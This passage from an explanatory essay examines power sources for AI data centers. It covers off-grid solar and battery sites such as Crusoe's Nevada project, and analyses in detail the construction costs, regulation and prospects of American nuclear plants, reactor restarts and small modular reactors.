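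Another approach is to store energy for longer. A system built large enough for winter has a large surplus of electricity in summer. That electricity is nearly free, so even an inefficient way of storing it might be worthwhile. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) considers hydrogen, which a plant can make by splitting water with surplus power and turn back into electricity months later. The data center developer Crusoe has agreed to buy 12 gigawatt-hours of iron-air batteries, according to ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator*. These batteries are meant to discharge over days instead of hours.

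### A small working example

Crusoe already has a data center in Sparks, Nevada, that runs on solar panels and used electric car batteries. It built the site with the battery recycler Redwood Materials. Crusoe (2026) reports 99.2% "operational availability" over seven months, which implies about 41 hours of downtime. According to Redwood Materials' *Redwood and Crusoe expand compute to 7x scale*, the companies built the system in just under four months.

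The site is small, and its power system is large for the data center it supplies. The companies describe a 12-megawatt microgrid with 63 megawatt-hours of batteries, but according to Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center*, the data center was a one-megawatt proof of concept. The batteries could run it for more than two and a half days, over four times as long as the batteries in S&P Global's design would last. The 99.2% figure is encouraging evidence that an off-grid solar site can work, but it comes from the companies selling the system and covers less than a year.

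Relying on solar and batteries will get harder as Crusoe expands from 4 modular data centers to 24, which ESS News says will bring demand to 20 megawatts. The original batteries could power that load for only about three hours, so the site will need much more storage or another source of power.

Land becomes a problem at larger sizes. The Nevada array covers 20 acres for one megawatt of computing. Handmer uses the same ratio to estimate that a one-gigawatt data center would need 20,000 acres, or about 31 square miles. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that local opposition and doubts about reliability are already troubling large off-grid projects, most of which plan to use gas.

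Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, expects solar and batteries to suit smaller data centers that work alongside the gigawatt campuses, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. Small sites can use low-voltage transformers, which are easier to get than high-voltage ones. The IEA expects solar generation for all American data centers, on and off the grid, to rise from around 20 terawatt-hours in 2025 to just under 100 in 2035, with gas still supplying much more.

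## Can nuclear power be built cheaply and soon enough?

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a generator. Reactors suit a data center's constant demand well because they run at night and through the winter. American reactors typically produce about 90% of their maximum possible output over a year, and much of the shortfall comes from planned shutdowns for refueling and maintenance. Reactors also don't need a gas pipeline or thousands of acres of land.

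American reactors have taken so long to build, and gone so far over budget, that AI companies are turning first to old plants for nuclear power. New reactors are unlikely to supply much of it before the 2030s. Potter studied why new reactors are hard to build in three newsletter essays in 2022, which he condensed into his 2023 essay on nuclear costs.

### What Vogtle cost

According to Potter's essay for the Institute for Progress, American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Researchers call this *negative learning*, meaning that costs rise instead of falling as an industry builds more. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the cost of an American plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear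 capacity doubled.

The newest American reactors, Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024. Potter expected them to cost about $8,000 per kilowatt before interest and nearly twice that with interest. With a 10% yearly capital charge and a 90% capacity factor, $8,000 per kilowatt comes to about $101 per megawatt-hour before fuel and operating costs. The combined-cycle gas plant in the earlier example costs $64 per megawatt-hour, including fuel.

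The final overnight cost was higher. The policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr., in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts it at $10,800 per kilowatt, or $137 per megawatt-hour. The full cost of about $35 billion comes to $15,700 per kilowatt, or $199 per megawatt-hour.

An AI company could afford even $199 per megawatt-hour. At that price, running one megawatt for a year costs $1.7 million, about 15% of the rent Microsoft pays Nebius for a megawatt of computing. Delay and the risk of failure are bigger obstacles. Vogtle took more than 14 years, while a large data center takes less than two. The owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned two unfinished reactors of the same design in 2017, after spending $9 billion. The reactors' estimated cost had risen from $9.8 billion to $25 billion.

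### How costs got out of hand

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling system has to work even when the plant is badly damaged. As engineers discovered more ways for a plant to fail, regulators added requirements. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Potter considers some of the added requirements justified. For example, engineers had not allowed for earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault.

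Much of the harm from the new rules came from applying them to plants already under construction. A company could get a construction permit without a finished design, so workers were often building one part of a plant while engineers were still changing another. If a pipe has to pass through a beam, an engineer can easily add a hole to the drawings before the beam is built. After that, workers may have to cut and reinforce the beam, or engineers may have to redesign the whole piping system.

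A nuclear site can employ 5,000 construction workers at once, so a change in one place can leave many of them waiting. In a 1980 study, workers lost 11 hours a week because they lacked materials or tools, 8 because other crews were in the way, and almost 6 redoing work. Altogether, nearly 75% of their time was unproductive. Nobody could predict how much work a plant would need, so owners often agreed to reimburse contractors for whatever they spent, which gave contractors little reason to save money.

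All this required more engineers, supervisors and inspectors, who accounted for over half of labor costs. Labor costs rose 18.7% a year between 1976 and 1988, compared with 7.7% for materials. Over those 12 years, labor costs grew to nearly eight times their original level and materials costs to 2.4 times.

Quality control made the materials more expensive too. The steel reinforcing bars in a nuclear plant are the same as those in other buildings, but builders have to test and document them much more thoroughly. Potter cites an estimate that such requirements account for 23% of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its structural steel. At California's Diablo Canyon plant, even moving a part that blocked another required an engineer's review, a new drawing and formal approval. There were thousands of these changes, and each took days or weeks.

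Many manufacturers decided that nuclear work wasn't worth the trouble, which reduced the number of suppliers and raised prices. American utilities then went decades without starting new plants, and the country lost much of its experience building them.

Vogtle's builders hoped to avoid these problems. They chose Westinghouse's AP1000, a simplified reactor with 60% fewer valves and 75% less piping than usual, and ordered large factory-built sections. Regulators had also begun approving complete designs before construction. But the compact layout made some parts almost impossible to install, factory sections often arrived late or defective, and every departure from the approved design now needed further approval. *Insights into Construction Delays at the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that the project's independent monitor, William Jacobs, listed the lack of a realistic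 schedule among the three main causes of delay.

### How much is regulation to blame?

Eash-Gates and colleagues split the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 parts and compared each part's cost in 1976 and 1987. *Indirect costs*, such as engineering, supervision and administration, accounted for 72% of the total increase. That fits Potter's account, but it doesn't show what caused the increase, because strict rules and poor planning both create work for engineers and supervisors.

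Potter writes that the study attributes at least 30% of the rise in plant costs to regulation. The study's figure covers only the rise in the cost of the containment building (the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor) between 1976 and 2017, and it counts only safety inspections and similar checks that interrupted work. Changes in design and engineering practice caused about another 30%, and many of these also had safety aims, so regulation's true share may be higher. Most of the rest came from falling productivity for other reasons, such as missing materials and low morale. The containment building's direct costs were only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, so these shares may not hold for a whole plant.

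Construction productivity has also remained poor since the regulatory turmoil of the 1970s. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) traces overruns particularly to civil works, the non-nuclear construction needed to build the plant and install the reactor. Looser rules alone would probably leave much of this problem unsolved.

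Some critics blame the high cost of American nuclear plants mostly on radiation rules. American regulators require companies to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable," a standard known as ALARA that can justify ever stricter measures. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that ALARA inevitably pushes the cost of nuclear power up to that of its competitors. Potter points out that every country has adopted ALARA, so it can't be the only reason American plants cost so much. But countries may enforce the standard very differently, so American enforcement could still be unusually expensive.

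Potter also stresses that public opposition limits how far regulators can relax the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once proposed exempting materials that would expose a person to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, about 0.2% of what the average American receives. Protests and lawsuits forced it to back down.

### Would better management be enough?

Potter's remedies come largely from an OECD study of dozens of plants. Companies should finish the design before they start building, then build it repeatedly with experienced crews. Regulators should keep the rules stable and exempt plants under construction from new ones. Governments should commit to a series of plants, so suppliers have a reason to invest.

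France did much of this when it built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000. Its state utility saved even good ideas from engineers for the next series of plants. At Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, the fourth reactor cost half as much as the first.

Potter then looks at the US Navy, which has built 500 reactor cores and follows nearly all of this advice. It used one reactor model in 98 submarines. The Navy had half of the design for its Virginia-class submarines ready when construction began, compared with 10% for the previous class. The cost of a Virginia-class submarine later fell from about $2.8 billion to less than $2 billion in 2004 dollars. Yet nuclear ships still cost much more than conventional ones. A 1961 Navy study put the difference at about 50% for a surface ship, and a 1982 estimate put it at 70% for a French submarine. Potter concludes that better management could make American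 reactors cheaper but, with current technology and safety requirements, probably wouldn't reduce electricity costs much.

Nuclear ships are an imperfect guide to the cost of nuclear power plants. About a third of the extra cost in the 1961 study was nuclear fuel, while the price of an oil-fired ship leaves out the oil it will burn. A power plant that is expensive to build can still be worthwhile if its fuel is cheap. A naval reactor also has to fit inside a hull and withstand combat. The Navy pays extra for ships that can travel at high speed without refueling, an ability a data center doesn't need.

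Devanney objects that the Navy has the same incentives as civilian regulators, who gain more from avoiding problems than from cutting costs. A former Navy engineer officer gives some support for this in Atomic Insights' *Are Nuclear Power Costs "Out of Control"*, recalling that the "nuclear" version of an identical part could cost 4 to 10 times as much. In *Building Back Nuclear in America*, Yang instead treats the Navy as a cost-effective builder that the civilian industry could learn from. The Navy's record shows that Americans can build reactors more cheaply with practice, but we can't tell from it how cheap a reactor could become if its builder had to compete with gas.

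### The evidence from South Korea and China

Pielke is more hopeful than Potter and argues that American costs rose because of policy choices. South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while reactors begun there between 2008 and 2013 cost $1,762 to $2,061. Chinese costs fell from about $5,180 to $1,300, which Pielke's sources attribute to replacing expensive imported parts with domestic ones.

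The table converts these overnight costs to 2023 dollars, using the inflation rate implied by Pielke's Vogtle figures, and applies the capital-cost formula.

| Reactors | Overnight cost per kW | Capital cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | $10,800 | $137 |
| South Korea, begun 2008–2013 | $2,460–$2,880 | $31–$37 |
| China, newest Hualong One | $1,800 | $23 |

A new gas plant at $3,000 per kilowatt has a capital cost of $38 per megawatt-hour. If American companies could build reactors at Korean prices, a reactor would cost no more to build than a gas plant does now, apart from interest during its longer construction. Its owner also would not have to buy gas.

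The Korean figures may be too favorable, however. Potter notes that they come from the utility and have not been independently audited, and Eash-Gates and colleagues say that independently verified data from China and Japan are largely missing as well. A 2012 scandal over parts certification, which delayed several Korean reactors, also shows that quality paperwork has a purpose.

Building the same reactor design repeatedly has had mixed effects on cost in the United States. Vogtle's Unit 4 cost less than Unit 3, and Pielke expects a series of ten identical reactors to save far more. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose as companies built more plants of each of four standard American designs. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same design shared a reactor model but differed in other ways, and the rules kept changing, so they were a poor test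 of what Potter and Pielke recommend.

New reactor projects in the United States may provide a better test. *Can America Build Enough Nuclear Reactors?* (Saunders and Poneman, 2026) describes a possible deal with South Korea for up to eight reactors in the United States, some perhaps of Korean design. The Trump administration wants ten large reactors with complete designs under construction by 2030, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). The recent Chinese and Korean projects that Potter praises took just under six years. At that speed, a reactor begun in 2030 would open around 2036.

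### What AI companies are buying

The quickest way to get nuclear power is to buy it from a plant already running. Potter's data center essay for the Institute for Progress mentions the best-known example, a campus that Amazon bought beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The campus had a 48-megawatt data center and room to expand to 960 megawatts. Potter uses it to show how large campuses were becoming but doesn't assess the deal as a way to get power. Amazon has since contracted for up to 1,920 megawatts from the plant through 2042.

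Amazon doesn't have to wait for a reactor to be built, but it depends on the rules for using the grid. Gravel2Gavel's *Powering Data Centers with Nuclear Generation* describes federal proceedings over how much data centers beside power plants should pay toward grid costs. Amazon's contract also adds no generation, so other customers may need a replacement for the power Amazon takes.

Restarting a closed reactor does add power. Constellation plans to reopen an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with Microsoft buying all of its output. The reactor was closed for economic reasons, as CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable* explains, and the 1979 partial meltdown happened in a different reactor there. The owner originally planned to restart it in 2028, but ANS (2025), the American Nuclear Society's news service, later gave an expected date of 2027. Constellation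 estimates that the restart would cost $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, which is less than a fifth of Vogtle's overnight cost.

The main uncertainty is whether regulators will approve the restart. In June 2026 the NRC preliminarily found that it would have no significant environmental impact, and ANS (2026) reports that federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer certain rights to the site. Few other closed reactors are suitable, and restarting one isn't always cheap. The Palisades plant in Michigan secured about $3.2 billion in government support, some of it to subsidize the utilities buying its power, according to TechSpot's *Big Tech's AI boom is reviving America's nuclear power debate*.

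New designs will take longer. Many are *small modular reactors* (SMRs), usually under about 300 megawatts, which developers hope to make largely in factories. TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, is slightly larger at 345 megawatts and is among the furthest along. The NRC (2026) authorized its construction permit on March 4, the first for a commercial reactor in ten years. ANS's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* reports that in 2020 the government hoped to have it running within seven years. Construction Owners' *NRC Approves Wyoming Advanced Nuclear Plant* (2026) now gives a target of 2030, and Faster, Please!'s *A nuclear step forward—maybe* gives an expected date of 2031. The plant will supply a utility's grid rather than a particular data center.

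Licensing is no longer the slowest step. The NRC approved TerraPower's permit 22 months after accepting the application, five months ahead of schedule. It has moved faster on a 300-megawatt SMR that the Tennessee Valley Authority plans to build at Clinch River. NRC staff recommended a permit in July 2026, about a year after accepting the application, and cut their estimate of the work from 25,000 hours to 16,500, according to ANS's *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation*.

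Both developers are using the older two-step process, so each will need another license before its reactor can operate. This process lets them adjust the design more easily during construction. But Potter partly blames it for the rework of the 1970s, so the outcome will depend on how much of the design is finished before construction starts and whether the rules stay the same.

### Small reactors and shipyards

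Potter suggests at the end of his nuclear essay that a large drop in cost may require a new way of building plants. Companies could use SMRs, or shipyards could make plants in large numbers and float them into position along the coast. Both approaches would move work away from the construction site, where productivity has been poor, though Vogtle's defective modules show that factory work can go wrong too.

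Small plants also have a cost disadvantage. In a 1980 breakdown that Potter uses, the reactor made up only 15% to 20% of the cost of an 1,100-megawatt plant, and engineering design cost nearly as much. A small plant still needs engineering, licensing, security and a control room, but it sells less electricity to pay for them.

The little cost evidence available is discouraging. *Walkthrough*, an unsigned design guide, reports that NuScale lost the buyers for its first planned small modular reactor (SMR) plant after the estimated cost reached $20,139 per kilowatt and the price of its power reached $119 per megawatt-hour. If the plant had to recover 10% of its construction cost each year, construction alone would come to $255 per megawatt-hour. The buyers left even at $119, a price that implies much cheaper financing or large subsidies.

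Gravel2Gavel cites a study by Idaho National Laboratory that is more favorable to nuclear. It found that powering a 300-megawatt data center entirely with renewables and batteries could cost more over time than using an SMR. That is plausible, given how expensive it is to supply the last few percent of a data center's power with solar. But the comparison relies on an SMR price that no American builder has yet achieved.

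Factories save money only if they make the same product many times. CleanTechnica (2026) objects that SMR developers are fragmenting the industry instead of repeating one design. AI companies may be adding to the problem by backing different designs. Slashdot's *The Case Against Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* reports that Amazon has invested in X-energy and Meta has a deal with Oklo.

Two startups, Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics, had achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in test reactors by June 2026, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in nuclear-news' *Trump's 'nuclear bros' race to deliver US atomic revival* (2026). Another startup, Aalo Atomics, designs reactors for AI data centers and hopes to ship hundreds or even thousands a year. Criticality is an important technical step, but a commercial reactor must also produce electricity reliably for years at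 a price customers will pay.

Blue Energy is the closest match to Potter's shipyard idea. According to *Startup plans to rejuvenate the nuclear power industry* (Winn, 2026), the company makes giant reactor sections in shipyards and moves them by barge, though crews still have to assemble them on site.

Someone also has to pay if the first plants go over budget. Wood Mackenzie observes that taxpayers or utility customers have ultimately backed every nuclear plant. Heatmap reports that a developer in Surry County, Virginia, plans to build its data centers first and add SMRs once they become cheaper, which would leave the early risk to others. Until then, data centers like these will need another source of power, and most developers who generate their own use gas.
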